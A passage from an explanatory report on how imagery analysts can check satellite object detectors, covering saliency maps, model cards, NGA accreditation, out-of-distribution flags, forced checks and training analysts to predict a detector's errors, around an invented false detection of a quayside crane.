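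Even an accurate probability can lead to different decisions depending on how the software draws it. *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) describes an experiment in which people imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire. They saw the probability that the cabin would burn, then chose whether to stay or pay to evacuate, and their choices affected a real payment. With the same probability, people were more likely to leave when they saw an array of icons than a phrase such as "5 out of 10". They were also more likely to leave when the icons were houses rather than squares, and when the icons were arranged randomly rather than in sequence. Using 100 icons instead of 10 made no difference.

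Matzen suggests that people treat pictures of uncertainty as more specific than numbers or words. A red glow over the quay might then seem more definite than "0.88", though both come from the same output. The wildfire results don't predict how this would affect an analyst's decision, because the cautious choice near a fire is to leave, while a cautious analyst might either report a doubtful ship or hold the report back.

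### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, such as the pixels that raised its score for "ship". It can look like a detection heat map, which instead shows where the model found ships.

One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the feature maps from a late layer of the network. The software gives each map a weight, w, equal to the average change in the score when the values in that map rise slightly. It then adds the weighted maps at each position and drops negative results:

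saliency at a position = max(0, w₁ × map₁ + w₂ × map₂ + …)

The software stretches the result over the image. For a tile 640 pixels wide, the last layer of a typical detector might have a grid of 20 × 20 values, so each value covers a square 32 pixels wide, or 9.6 metres on the ground, which is longer than many trucks. Colour over the crane's base could therefore also cover the rails, whether or not the detector used them. LIME and SHAP work from the image itself. LIME hides patches and records how the score changes, and SHAP divides the credit for the score among patches by testing them in many combinations.

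These maps can show that a model relies on the background. If the colour for "ship" repeatedly falls on dark water instead of hulls, developers have good reason to test the model on ships in dry dock. The pattern is easier to trust when it appears in hundreds of images than when it appears in one.

At the Halvik quay, however, the saliency map would probably colour the boom. The analyst would find this reassuring, because it would suggest that the model had based its detection on the ship. But a saliency map can only show how much each part of the model's input influenced its answer. The input did not include the older images, the chart or the transponder record, so the map cannot show that they would have changed the answer.

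A heat map of one image can even miss a cue that the model learned in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models (2025)* describes a sheep-and-cow classifier that learned to rely on a red patch the researchers had added to training images. When the classifier later mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, Grad-CAM could not highlight the missing patch, but a method that traced the decision back to influential training images did find it. Similarly, a detector that learned to expect a wake behind every ship might miss a moored one, and a heat map of that image could not highlight the missing wake.

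### Can saliency maps expose errors?

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Depending on the network and site, 47 to 66 per cent of positive calls were false.

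The maps often highlighted the wrong place. Across 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 57.5 per cent of the time. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8 per cent of the time.

To see whether a plausible map meant a correct call, the researchers measured how strongly it concentrated on the chest. They compared this with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its raw score and the threshold. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct call from that network beats a randomly chosen false one on each measure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

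| Test site | Concentration of the map | Model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence helped modestly to identify false calls everywhere, while the maps helped only in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi calls cut the share that were false from 57 to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50 per cent. Combining the two signals did not help. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany false calls. The combined error detector learned that pattern and then did worse in Hanoi, where more concentrated maps were more likely to accompany correct calls.

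The maps changed when the researchers scrambled parts of the network, as they should if they depend on what the model has learned. But Chapagai and colleagues explain that for some networks, the map is exactly the class score spread over the image, apart from a fixed constant and the negative values that Grad-CAM drops. Such a network computes the score by averaging each feature map over the image, multiplying the averages by their weights and adding them up. Grad-CAM applies the same weights, up to a constant factor, to the feature maps before they are averaged. A high score therefore tends to produce a bright map, whether the call is right or wrong.

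No readers took part in this test. A radiologist might notice things that the concentration measure ignores, such as colour on the wrong lung, but tests with people give little reason to expect this. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. *Sparks of Explainability (2025)* describes experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions with explanations, without them, or with a control map that highlighted conspicuous parts of the image regardless of the model. People given the control map predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people given no explanation.

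People may also see that a model uses the background and not consider this a fault. *When more precision is worse (2026)* asked people to evaluate an AI from explanations of the concepts it had learned. When the AI represented all the relevant features correctly, participants rated it the same whether the backgrounds stayed constant or varied, so they did not seem to notice that it might also have learned an irrelevant background. In some other combinations, they rated the faulty representation higher. These explanations were not saliency maps, but a map that shows a model relying on water would also help only if the user saw that as a fault.

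### When to show the marks

Boxes that appear with the image save the most time. Sandia's participants found a correctly marked T about a third faster than an unmarked one. But when the analyst first sees the quay, it already has a box labelled "ship" on it, and an alert headed "possible military loading" suggests an explanation before she has looked. She will also tend to look at the boxes first, as participants did in Deza and colleagues' experiment.

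If the analyst has to request the detection boxes, she can first look at the image without them. This also reduces clutter. The risk is that she will either press the key that shows the boxes out of habit or press it only when she feels unsure. In the second case, she may miss a ship in a corner that she feels sure is empty.

The third option is for the analyst to record her own findings before the software shows any marks. She can then look again wherever she and the detector disagree, provided that someone can find out which was right. If she finds 75 per cent of ships, the detector finds 80 per cent, and their misses are independent, together they would find 95 per cent. In practice they would find fewer, because both would miss some of the same small or hidden ships.

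An unaided first search is practical only over small areas. At ten seconds per tile, searching the square kilometre around the Halvik port, about 27 tiles, would take less than five minutes. The 10,000-square-kilometre launcher search would take about 750 hours. A team could search key sites unaided before showing boxes. Elsewhere, it could show boxes immediately and check a random sample of unmarked tiles for misses.

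People who answer before seeing advice can still switch to a wrong answer when the advice is wrong, as Horowitz and Kahn's respondents sometimes did. The survey had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it did not measure how much answering first protected respondents. The Halvik analyst might also mistake the crane for a ship on her own first search, and the detector's box would then confirm her error.

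### A screen for the Halvik analyst

The evidence favours a small mark on the image, separated from the object by a gap, that the analyst can hide by pressing a key. Dots suit crowded yards, and loose boxes suit large objects whose edges matter. The surroundings should keep their normal brightness.

Scores are useful for ordering the queue if tests in similar places show that correct detections tend to score higher than false ones. Otherwise, the software should leave the scores out, since random scores seem to do more harm than no scores. Graded marks need the same test. Saliency maps probably shouldn't always be shown beside each alert. Developers can compare hundreds of maps, so they are more likely than analysts to notice that a detector relies on water.

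None of these formats gives the analyst the evidence she needs to reject the crane. The screen should put the last clear image of the same berth beside the alert, at the same scale and with its date. She could then see in seconds, without searching the archive, that the same shape was already at the quay, and dismiss the crane nearly as easily as a pontoon.

A team could test this with little effort by giving two groups of analysts the same alerts, including real ships and false positives as plausible as the crane, and showing the earlier image to only one group. The team should report how many real ships each group rejects, because an earlier image of an empty berth or a different ship might also mislead analysts.

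## Showing analysts what the model was not trained or tested to recognise

An earlier image of the berth helps the analyst only if she studies it before accepting the alert, and nothing in the alert itself suggests that the crane needs more care than the fishing boats. The software could give her reasons to check. It could tell her what the developers built and tested the model for, whether today's image differs from the ones they used, and what evidence the model never received. Each fact says something different about the crane:

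| Information | For the crane at Halvik | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was built and tested for | "Crane" is not on its list of types | When developers retrain or retest it |
| Whether the image is unfamiliar | Nothing unusual: a clear summer day and a normal viewing angle | With each image |
| What evidence the model did not use | Two years of images, the chart, the transponder record | As new evidence arrives |

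If the software gave her only the middle row, it would reassure her about a false detection.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. The document describes the intended uses, the uses the developers advise against, the training and test data, and the accuracy measures, including the threshold used to calculate them. They also asked developers to break the results down by anything likely to affect accuracy, including the camera and the lighting, because an average can hide a bad result. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a program that rates the toxicity of online comments. Many developers now publish such cards.

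An invented card for the Halvik detector might include these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Counting vessels and vehicles in daylight satellite images |
| Advised against | Telling military trucks from civilian ones |
| Known look-alikes | Quayside cranes, pontoons, dredging pipes |
| Open water | 94% of 1,200 "ship" detections correct |
| Harbours | 71% of 340 "ship" detections correct |
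| Not tested | Snow; views more than 30 degrees from vertical |

Listing look-alikes would help most with the crane. Developers cannot list everything a detector is unable to identify, but they could run it on imagery of sites similar to those the analysts watch and list the objects it most often gets wrong. The list would still omit look-alikes from places nobody had checked, so it should be headed "known look-alikes" to keep analysts from assuming that the detector identifies everything else correctly.

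In *"Hello AI"*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists, as potential users of an AI assistant, what they wanted to know about it. The interviews took place before, during and after the pathologists saw a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do well, and its point of view, such as how readily it would call a borderline case serious. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

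An imagery analyst has similar questions. If she knew that the developers had set a low threshold to avoid missing ships, she would expect more false detections. But the study recorded what information pathologists wanted, and people do not always make better decisions when they get the information they ask for. At Sandia, Gastelum listed a model's architecture, training data and expected performance as things that an interface could show users, and planned later experiments on the effect of showing them.

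The analyst may read a printed card in her first week and have forgotten the harbour figure by the time the crane appears. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tried cards that let people explore the documentation and run the model on their own examples. They interviewed 30 people, including analysts who use language models without formal training in machine learning, and concluded that such users need guidance and careful design to make sense of a card. They did not measure whether the cards led to better decisions. In an interactive card for Halvik, the analyst could click on the word "ship" and see the false detections from the harbour tests, including cranes.

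### Maps of what developers have tested

The software can also select the relevant part of the card for her. Satellite operators record the sensor, date, position and viewing angle with each image. A program can compare these with the developers' test records and print one line beside the alert, such as "harbour, summer, this sensor: 71% of ship detections correct". The comparison requires no machine learning. In the Air Force's experimental missile test, it would have shown that both the sensor and the angle were new, before anyone relied on the detection model's confidence score.

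The records must list combinations of conditions. Galois's ship detector made its errors on images of harbours from an unfamiliar satellite. If the developers had kept separate lists of tested settings and tested satellites, harbours and that satellite could both have been listed as covered, even if the detector had never been tested on the two together.

However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Six regions, four seasons, three sensors and three ranges of viewing angle make 216. Even a large test, with 2,000 real ships, would average about nine ships per combination. If the detector found eight of nine, its true recall for that combination could plausibly be from 57 to 98 per cent. Many combinations would have no ships. The display should therefore give the number of test objects beside each percentage and leave untested combinations blank rather than fill them in from an average.

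The interface should also show training coverage and test coverage separately. If developers trained a model on winter images but didn't test it on any, nobody knows how well it works in winter. If they tested it on winter images without training it on any, and found that it works well, the analyst need not worry about the gap in training.

Ecologists already draw maps of this kind for models that predict, for instance, where a species can live. In *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) describe a method that compares each new place with the training sites on variables such as rainfall and altitude:

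dissimilarity = distance to the most similar training site ÷ average distance between training sites

The distances are differences in the variables rather than kilometres, weighted by how much each variable matters to the model. A cut-off taken from the training data marks the "area of applicability". In simulations, cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) gave a close estimate of the model's error inside this area, but not outside it.

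A similar map for a ship detector could use climate, type of coast and density of buildings. It would be much coarser than the image tiles the detector processes, so it might show that Halvik resembles the training ports but not that one quay has a crane.

A map of where a detector works poorly would also show an adversary where to hide equipment. SpaceNews reports that Whitworth warned in 2024 that clever adversaries would try to confound training data and models. An agency therefore has reason to restrict such maps, but the analysts who act on the detections need them.

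### What NGA accredits

NGA has begun to set its own standards for computer vision models. In August 2024 its director, Whitworth, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that he linked the pilot to positive identification and said a mistaken identification might force the country or an alliance to apologise. Many details were undecided at the launch.

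NGA (2024) says that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". On that definition, a detector could presumably pass if its developers had tested it carefully and recorded that it does badly in snow. An analyst who saw only the word "accredited" on her screen might assume that the detector was reliable for the snowy image in front of her.

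By May 2025 the agency had set criteria for an "NGA model card" and accredited two models. Whitworth said that NGA Maven used one and that a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. He wanted accreditation to be quick and repeatable. In May 2026 the agency opened accreditation to companies in a campaign that ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process that could give firms with accredited models an advantage for government contracts.

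The card matters more when an outside company supplies the model. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models from scratch. Only the company that trained a model may know which ports, seasons and objects were missing from the training images, so NGA's analysts depend on it to record them.

In these announcements, NGA officials do not say whether the results reach analysts, what the card contains, who can read it, or whether Maven displays any of it beside a detection. The agency plans a common platform for managing labels, models and detections, which it says will serve both analysts and customers. Linking each detection to its model's card there would be an obvious step, but NGA does not mention doing so. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* reports that NGA introduced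 standard disclosures for AI-generated products in June 2025. A reader could learn from these that AI helped to make a product, but an analyst needs to know much more than that about a detection.

Anna Rubinstein, NGA's first chief of responsible AI, said that people must understand where a model will succeed and fail "so we know where to look for problems to emerge". DefenseScoop quoted her in *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, a report on the agency's course for developers and users.

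Accreditation may also be too slow for some models. Whitworth described GAMBLER, a field system that lets troops train a detector for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. A 90-day review would take far longer than the training. On the day troops first used such a model, its card would be mostly blank, and they should be able to see which parts are blank.

### How software flags an unfamiliar image

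An image's records may not mention everything that makes it unfamiliar, such as smoke, half-melted snow or a new style of roof, so the software has to look for differences in the pixels. A separate calculation on the neural network's features can pick out many unfamiliar images. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column for computing professionals, argues that a network cannot detect that someone is using it improperly and warn the user. That claim is too strong for unfamiliar images, but closer to the truth for the crane.

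Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) describe one such calculation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It works like this:

1. The developers run every training image through the network and save its *feature vector*, the list of numbers the network produces just before it chooses a label.
2. They scale each vector to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. When a new image arrives, the software computes its vector in the same way and finds the closest saved vectors.
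4. It measures the distance to the k-th closest, for example the tenth, so that a single odd training image cannot make a strange input look familiar.
5. It flags the image if that distance is above a threshold.

In symbols, with z for the new vector and z₍ₖ₎ for its k-th closest saved vector:

unfamiliarity = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, calculated over hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two or three. Two identical vectors are 0 apart, and two at right angles are about 1.41 apart. Developers usually choose the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images fall below it, so the other 5 per cent get a false flag.

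Sun and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies ordinary photographs into 1,000 types. At that threshold, their strongest version failed to flag many unfamiliar photographs:

| Unfamiliar photographs | Wrongly accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Textures | 16% |
| Plants | 30% |
| Scenes, first collection | 49% |
| Scenes, second collection | 59% |
| Average | 38% |

A rival method, which summarises the training features with bell curves, wrongly accepted 63 per cent of unfamiliar photographs on average. The new method is clearly better but still misses more than a third. Scenes are probably the hardest to recognise as unfamiliar because they contain many objects the network has seen in other surroundings.

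For a detector, the software would compute a vector for each box. The earlier launcher search produced 289 alerts at the lower threshold, and if all of them were familiar, the software would falsely flag about 14. Checking every tile instead would produce about 13,600 false flags among 271,000 familiar tiles. But a check limited to boxes would skip the tiles where the detector marked nothing, and the detector can miss launchers in those tiles when the scene is unfamiliar.

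The software could summarise the tile flags by district. The expected number of flags among the 27 tiles around Halvik is about one. If 11 were flagged, the display could shade the port and warn that both the boxes there and the areas without boxes need more checking. Because neighbouring tiles look alike, their flags are not independent evidence, so a few more than expected should not trigger a warning.

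### Why the crane looks familiar

Here are four invented detections at a flagging threshold of 0.60:

| Detection | Distance to tenth-closest training example | Flag? | Is the label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat in the harbour | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| Crane with its boom lowered, marked "ship" | 0.35 | No | No |
| Ship in dry dock | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Patch of melting snow, marked "truck" | 0.85 | Yes | No |

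The distance helps with the snow but not with the crane, because the network calculates the "ship" score and the distance from the same features. The crane's features resemble those of ships, which gives it a score of 0.88 and also puts it close to the ships in the training set. A network sometimes gives a high score to features far from anything in training, and the distance is useful in those cases, but it tends not to reveal errors caused by resemblance.

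Running the check on a wider crop that includes the rails might help if the network represents the combination of a long pale shape and rails underneath it. The check would still not use the old images or the chart, and it could also flag real ships at unusual berths. An analyst looking for hidden equipment might welcome those flags, provided the software marks the detections without removing them.

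Sightline Intelligence sells a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a known class, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. The company says that this reduces false classifications and the operator's mental load, but the article gives no error rates. Rejection may suit a small drone that has to act on clear detections, but it is riskier in intelligence work, because the system could also reject a launcher that an adversary has recently modified.

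The software should not put a green tick on an image it has not flagged. It would have checked only that the boom resembled its training examples, but the analyst might take the tick as approval. Some staff took the absence of a warning about Minab in much the same way.

### Evidence beside the detection

A list of the available evidence that the model did not use for this berth would be more useful than a permanent notice that "this model uses one image", which analysts would soon stop reading. The list might read "not used: 41 earlier images, the newest clear one from 6 August; nautical chart; transponder record". The software can compile it by searching the archive for the detection's coordinates. The list should also show what material is missing, because having no earlier images is different from having earlier images that all show an empty quay.

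Showing the evidence is better still. In *Importance of Comparison of Current and Prior Mammograms in Breast Cancer Screening* (2007), Roelofs, Karssemeijer and colleagues had radiologists read screening mammograms with and without the same women's earlier ones. The radiologists performed better with the earlier images, but the benefit was smaller when they saw them only on request, which is a reason to open the earlier image of the quay automatically. Imagery analysts may benefit less, because ships routinely come and go and a port changes more from week to week than a breast does between screenings.

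Areas where the detector drew no boxes also need labels. A blank area can mean that the detector searched it under tested conditions and found nothing, that it searched under untested conditions and found nothing, or that cloud prevented a search. The display could leave the first blank, shade the second and hatch the third. These labels matter more when software helps to decide which images people open, as Rear Admiral Baker said it does at NGA. If a detector misses everything in an unfamiliar port, analysts may never open that port's image and so never discover the misses.

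These displays of unused evidence and unsearched ground are only proposals for imagery analysts' detectors. They also depend on records that agencies may keep in separate systems, as happened with the analyst's note about the site in Minab.

### Requiring a check before acceptance

An analyst in a hurry can ignore all of this and press "accept". Software can prevent that by making her do something first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach, which they call *cognitive forcing*, in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants tried to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The experiment compared no AI and two ordinary displays of suggestions and explanations with three forcing designs, in which participants had to ask for the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing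 it, or wait for it to appear.

Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than with the ordinary displays, but they gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. An agency that chose software by user satisfaction could therefore reject the version that most reduces overreliance among its analysts. The benefit was larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may do little for analysts who dislike it.

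The experiment does not show how long such an effect lasts. An analyst who has to tick "I have checked the context" on every alert will probably learn to tick it without checking. The officer who described his work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." could have ticked such a box just as automatically.

A pause also gives the analyst no new evidence. Pausing can help someone judging a meal remember which foods contain starch, but staring at the crane for another 30 seconds may only make it look more like a ship. At Halvik, the check should open the earlier image and display a question that she can answer only by looking at it, such as "Was the same shape here on 6 August?" She could choose "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Occasional alerts with known answers would show whether she still looks at the earlier image.

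Checking the 289 alerts from the launcher search would take about 96 minutes at 20 seconds each. Checking a million detections a day would take about 5,600 hours, or the full working day of nearly 700 people. The software therefore has to select which alerts need a check. Selecting only those with low confidence scores would leave the crane unchecked. It would be better to select by consequence, requiring a check before a detection enters a report, raises an alert of military activity or goes on a list of possible targets. The pontoons would then need no check unless somebody wanted to report them.

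### A screen for the crane

Suppose the alert headed "possible military loading" arrives on 14 August. The new image fills the left half of the screen, with a loose box around the boom that the analyst can hide. The rest of the screen has these parts:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | Status of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier images, right half, at the same scale | The same shape at the quay on 6 August and 29 July | Tested with radiologists; a proposal for detector alerts |
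| Line on test results, under the box | "Harbours: 71% of 340 ship detections correct. Known look-alikes: quayside cranes, pontoons" | Developers use model cards; showing them beside an alert is a proposal |
| Warning of an unfamiliar image | Nothing, and no green tick | Tested on photographs; on sale in a military product that rejects such inputs |
| Unused evidence, under the earlier images | "Chart: mud at low tide. Transponder: no signal from this berth" | Proposal |
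| Hatching over unsearched ground | Cloud over the east end of the harbour | Proposal |
| Question before "accept" | "Was the same shape here on 6 August?" | Forced checks tested on meal choices; this question is a proposal |

The analyst relies mostly on the two earlier images. She sees the pale shape in both, notices the rails beneath it, and reads "quayside cranes" in the list of look-alikes. She answers "yes" and rejects the detection, judging the object to be a crane. The chart supports her decision, but the lack of a transponder signal adds little.

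A "yes" should not automatically reject the alert. If a naval ship had been moored at the quay since July, the same shape would appear in both earlier images, and she would have to judge the object itself. She has to open the evidence to answer the question, but she still decides whether to reject the alert.

Developers can also use her rejection. MeriTalk reports that, according to Baker, NGA structures analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. At Halvik, the software could save the crop with the label "crane" for the next round of training, after a second person had checked it. It could also attach her note to the berth, with the date and the image she relied on. The software should still send alerts from the berth, because the next pale shape at the quay may be a ship, but it should show her note beside each alert when it opens.

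## Training analysts to predict a model's errors

The saved note about the crane appears only at the berth where the analyst has already rejected that detection. At another port she has no note, so she has to know where the detector tends to go wrong. Training should teach her to look at an image before any boxes appear and say where the model will probably make a mistake. At the new port, she might point to a gantry crane and a dredging pipe, and expect few errors in the open water.

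An instructor can test whether an analyst can predict a model's errors by showing her 40 scenes without the model's detection boxes and having her mark where she expects false detections. The instructor then turns the boxes on and compares them with her marks. Asking her whether detectors make mistakes would be a much weaker test, since nearly everyone knows they do.

### Error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's *error boundary* as the division between the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Users rely on their own idea of this boundary, which they form from experience. Where that idea is wrong, they accept false answers or reject correct ones.

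Three things affect how hard a boundary is to learn:

- **Parsimony**, or how short its description is. "Wrong about ships at quays with crane rails" is one rule with two features. Adding "and about trucks beside melting snow" makes it two rules.
- **Stochasticity**, or how often the rule fails to predict an error. If the detector marks the Halvik crane as a ship every time the boom is down, the analyst can learn a firm rule. If it does so on seven days in ten for no visible reason, she can learn only a rate.
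- **The number of features** she can see. With more features, there are more possible rules to consider.

The researchers tested these ideas in an online game, with 25 workers in each condition. Objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

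Participants scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed two. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

Marvin was wrong about every small circle, but one worker first learned to reject its answers only on small red ones. The worker then lost money on small blue circles, and got both colors right only after about 45 rounds. For the detector, the useful rule is about long steel structures over water. An analyst who decided that it was wrong "at Halvik's quay" would have too narrow a rule, as the worker did at first, and one who distrusted it in every port would have too broad a rule.

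Marvin's errors were more regular than a real detector's. A detector can fail on one of two cranes that look identical to a person, because it responds to a difference in the pixels that people can't see. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well the average person learns.

If people do learn simple boundaries more easily, a buyer might sensibly choose a detector that makes slightly more errors if its errors are easier to predict. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

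People who know when a model fails can also avoid those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the researchers made the AI fail in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who had learned this could draw the enemy elsewhere before turning the AI on. Similarly, an analyst who knows about the crane could request an image from a different angle, or one taken when the port normally raises the boom.

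### When an update moves the boundary

A better model can make a trained analyst's results worse. Suppose testers run two versions of the Halvik detector on the same 1,000 objects, some of which are ships:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cranes marked as ships | 100 | 10 |
| Mussel rafts marked as ships | 0 | 40 |
| Total errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that reach the analyst's report | 0 | 40 |

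The analyst has learned to check every "ship" beside a crane and to accept the rest. The update halves the detector's errors, but 40 of them are now away from cranes, where she doesn't check. Even if her checks never fail, the errors in her report rise from 0 to 40.

Developers can measure this risk before they release an update. They take the objects that the old version got right and calculate the share that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 860 of 900, or 96 per cent. The other 40 are worth showing to analysts, because their old habits will fail on them. In a separate 2019 paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues treat the problem as a trade-off between performance and compatibility. A developer may have to accept a few more errors overall to avoid new ones in cases where users have learned to trust the model.

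### Warnings and practice with failures

The easiest training to give is a warning that the system makes mistakes, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. The review predates attempts to teach people a particular model's errors, so it does not rule out that such training could work.

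In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later relied less blindly on the alarms and missed fewer faults when no alarm sounded, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

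The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on wrong diagnoses. Still, the result makes sense, since participants had practised on cases where the model missed something and had learned to check when it flagged nothing. Practice with missed ships should encourage the Halvik analyst to search unmarked water, but may do little to stop her accepting the crane. She also needs practice with false detections, including ones as convincing as the crane.

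The timing of failures may matter too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second experience of a failure. The failures affected behaviour more than the length of time did. After a month with few detector errors, an analyst may therefore need to see a new example of an error more than to be reminded again that errors happen.

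### Teaching by selected examples

An instructor can choose examples that show where the boundary lies instead of waiting for errors to turn up. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. An algorithm picked nine examples, choosing at each step the one expected to reduce the team's errors most. Each worker then went through four steps for each example:

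1. Answer the question, or let the AI answer it.
2. See the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. See two contrasting examples that help to show how far the lesson extends.
4. Write a rule for when to use the AI on similar questions.

In the test that followed, the 50 taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100, hardly more than the 57.6 of an untaught group. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which gave them an advantage. The taught workers scored higher than the untaught group when they answered for themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and lower when they handed the question to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

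The half of the taught workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at musicians. The nine-point gap may exaggerate the value of a correct rule, since careful workers would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. But it suggests that instructors should read the rules trainees write, because the class average may not show that half the analysts have learned the wrong rule about cranes, for example.

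### Teaching the rule itself

The next version of the method gave people the rule. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a real object detector, Faster R-CNN, to find traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. They first recorded how well 25 people did the task with and without the detector. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar images in which people relied on the detector too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words, such as highways at night with little traffic.

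In each lesson, a person judged an image, learned whether they and the detector had been right, and then saw the description of the whole group, with advice on whether to use the detector there. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Everyone in the study, taught or not, also saw a short card with the detector's accuracy in different scenes. About 50 people took part in each condition:

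| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| People with the detector, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Practice and feedback, without written rules | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Full lessons with rules | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Advice beside each image, no lessons | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| Full lessons and advice beside each image | 79.9% | 7.6 |

People who used the detector without lessons did no better than people alone or the detector alone. Those who also had the full lessons were more accurate than either, and faster than people who used the detector without lessons. This is among the most relevant results for imagery analysts because the aid was a working detector and the lessons covered its actual errors.

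It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Only the full lessons produced a statistically significant gain over no lessons, but they beat practice with feedback by just 2.2 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The full lessons and the practice condition also used groups of images found by different algorithms. Feedback after each decision may account for much of the benefit, so a team that can't produce good written rules could still give analysts marked examples and tell them which answers were right.

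The same approach did not improve scores on multiple-choice questions, where people scored 75.0 per cent with the AI and no lessons, and 74.4 per cent with both. The researchers suggest this was because the AI was about 20 points more accurate than the people, which left less to gain from overruling it, and because its explanations often indicated uncertainty. A detector's box around a crane doesn't indicate uncertainty, so lessons may help more there.

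Rules can come from developers as well as algorithms. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers pass on what they learn in testing as short descriptions of how a model performs on particular groups of cases. The known look-alikes listed on the Halvik detector's card are a basic version of such descriptions.

### Thirty minutes with 32 intelligence analysts

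*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested training on 32 working analysts employed by the US government, though their task was to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones rather than to predict a model's errors. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote lesson and judged 40 more. The lesson used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to show typical faults, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, unreadable text and impossible shadows.

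The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a starting level of 72 per cent, and by 14.2 points on real photographs. These figures probably overstate the effect of the lesson. One group saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the reverse order. The paper's regression takes the difference between the two groups' improvements as the effect of training. But both groups had the lesson, so that difference mostly shows that set A was easier. The published coefficients imply these scores:

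| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% | +10 |

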